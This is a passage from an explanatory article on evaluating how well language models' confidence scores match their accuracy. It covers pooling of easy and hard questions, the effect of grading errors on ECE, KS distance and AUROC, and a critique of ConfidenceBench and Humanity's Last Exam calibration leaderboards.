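The same values would mislead a company whose users ask only hard questions, since the score can't separate correct from incorrect answers to those questions. They would also mislead anyone who compares them with results on a different mix of easy and hard questions. With 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the KS distance would fall from 0.625 to 0.402 and AUROC from 0.81 to 0.70, although the model would behave as before on each kind of question.

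Pooling can also hide separation. Suppose the model gives correct answers a confidence of 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.5 on the easy set, but 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard set. AUROC is a perfect 1 within each set. With the sets pooled it is 0.34, worse than guessing, because wrong answers to hard questions get higher confidence than right answers to easy ones.

Questions within a single benchmark also differ in difficulty. As a control, Wang and colleagues took the confidence scores an early version of a model had given its own answers and assigned them to later versions' answers to the same questions. The copied scores contain no information about the new answers, but their AUROC on TriviaQA was still 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the later versions' own sampling-based scores. On questions where one later version was right and another wrong, the copied scores had an AUROC of exactly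 0.5, because each question contributes one right and one wrong answer with the same score. Any score that is higher for common facts than for obscure ones can therefore achieve much of the separation seen on the full set.

An evaluator can avoid the effect of pooling by calculating the KS distance for each question set and averaging the results, or by computing AUROC only over pairs of answers from the same set. The pooled value is also useful if users will see a mixture of questions similar to the test mixture.

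### What grading errors do to both measures

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of the correct answers at every confidence score and makes no other mistakes. In the example, it labels 630 of the 700 correct answers as correct, and the incorrect group grows from 300 to 370 because it includes the other 70.

| Measure | True labels | With grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Signed gap | 0.065 | 0.135 |
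| ECE | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| KS distance | 0.357 | 0.290 |
| AUROC | 0.721 | 0.680 |

The signed gap doubles, but ECE rises only slightly. The errors increase the apparent overconfidence at the three lower scores. But at 0.85, they lower the measured accuracy from 0.95 to 0.855, which hides nearly all of the underconfidence.

The KS distance shrinks because only 300 of the 370 answers in the incorrect group, or 81%, are really wrong. If grading errors are unrelated to the score, the KS distance and the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 both shrink by the factor

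$$u + v - 1$$

where $u$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $v$ is the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. Here $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.81.

The same grader lowers the measured separation more for an accurate model than for an inaccurate one. If it rejects 2% of correct answers and a model gets 950 of 1,000 right, the group marked incorrect contains 50 wrong answers and 19 right ones, and a true KS distance of 0.50 is measured as 0.36. For a model that gets 300 right, the group contains 700 wrong answers and only six right ones, and the same distance is measured as 0.496. Measured separation on a benchmark could therefore fall as models improve, because grading errors make up more of the apparent mistakes.

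Labeling errors whose frequency varies with the confidence score can raise or lower the measures, which may be why Mistral's AUROC fell when Cacioli corrected the TriviaQA labels.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, compares 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models must give an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and are told that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

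The last column of the table is the Brier score that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would get.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
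| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Across all 15 models, accuracy and ECE have a correlation of about −0.8, or −0.7 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of this effect without discarding any answers. Some of these models still differ in ECE by more than accuracy can explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had twice the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6, though both were right about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the ECE of Opus 4.6, though it was nearly as accurate.

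Differences in accuracy also make Brier scores hard to compare. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. But a random guesser is wrong so often that stating low confidence earns a good score. A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by stating its own average accuracy every time. For Claude Opus 4.1, with an accuracy of 0.67, that baseline is 0.22, and its actual score of 0.191 is better. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are clearly worse than their own baselines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with its own. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 beats its baseline by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.040.

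The smallest differences in ECE mean little. With 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.103 could have an average ECE of up to about 0.057 by chance, so the human tester's 0.053 is compatible with perfect calibration. The published standard deviations, mostly between 0.002 and 0.02, show how much a model's results varied when it answered the same questions again, not how much they would change with 200 different questions.

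Refusals also complicate comparisons between models, because the benchmark replaces each one with a random answer at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals of word-lookup questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so their calibration scores partly reflect copyright policy rather than well-judged uncertainty.

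The four categories also differ greatly in difficulty, so the benchmark's overall scores pool easy and hard questions. The human tester got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the arithmetic, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. (These average 66%, not the 70.5% published for the whole test, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Someone with those results who gave each category's average accuracy as their confidence on every question in it would have an ECE of 0, a KS distance of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.81, without distinguishing any two questions of the same kind. The published results would be more useful if they included a measure of separation within each category.

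### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers and safety organisations often cite calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that the organisation's Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including miscalibration on this exam. If that test measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, a model can look safer just by answering more questions correctly.

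In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had a root-mean-square calibration error of 39%. Across the 53 models with a published calibration error, accuracy and calibration error have a correlation of about −0.83. Models with one percentage point more accuracy have about one point less calibration error, on average. We would expect this slope if all the models were equally confident and differed only in accuracy.

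Mean confidence can't exceed the sum of accuracy and the root-mean-square error if both are measured on the same answers. The last column of the next table gives this sum for models that Scale Labs listed in February 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
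| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error is three points lower than GPT-5 Pro's, but it is also about three points more accurate, so the difference is no evidence that it gives lower confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 33 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick's, but its accuracy is 40 points higher, which alone could account for the whole difference in error.

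Other differences on the leaderboard are too large for accuracy to explain. In November, two models with accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% had calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The first had a mean confidence of at most about 67%, so it must have given many of its answers confidence scores well below 100%. It also had a much lower calibration error than the most accurate model, even though lower accuracy tends to raise calibration error.

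The choice of questions also raises these errors. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models of the time got wrong, or answered no better than chance if the question was multiple-choice. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions selected this way. If it gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9, about 100 of them will be wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, its accuracy is 0 and its ECE is 0.9. The questions were not selected using later models, but those models probably share some of the earlier models' mistakes. The leaderboard's errors are therefore good evidence that models fail to recognise unusually hard questions, and weaker evidence about their confidence in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four ConfidenceBench categories, but its thinking version has a calibration error of 46% on Humanity's Last Exam.

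As models improve, low calibration errors on this exam will become easier to reach. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. A model with 80% accuracy that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of only 20%, matching the lowest on the November leaderboard.
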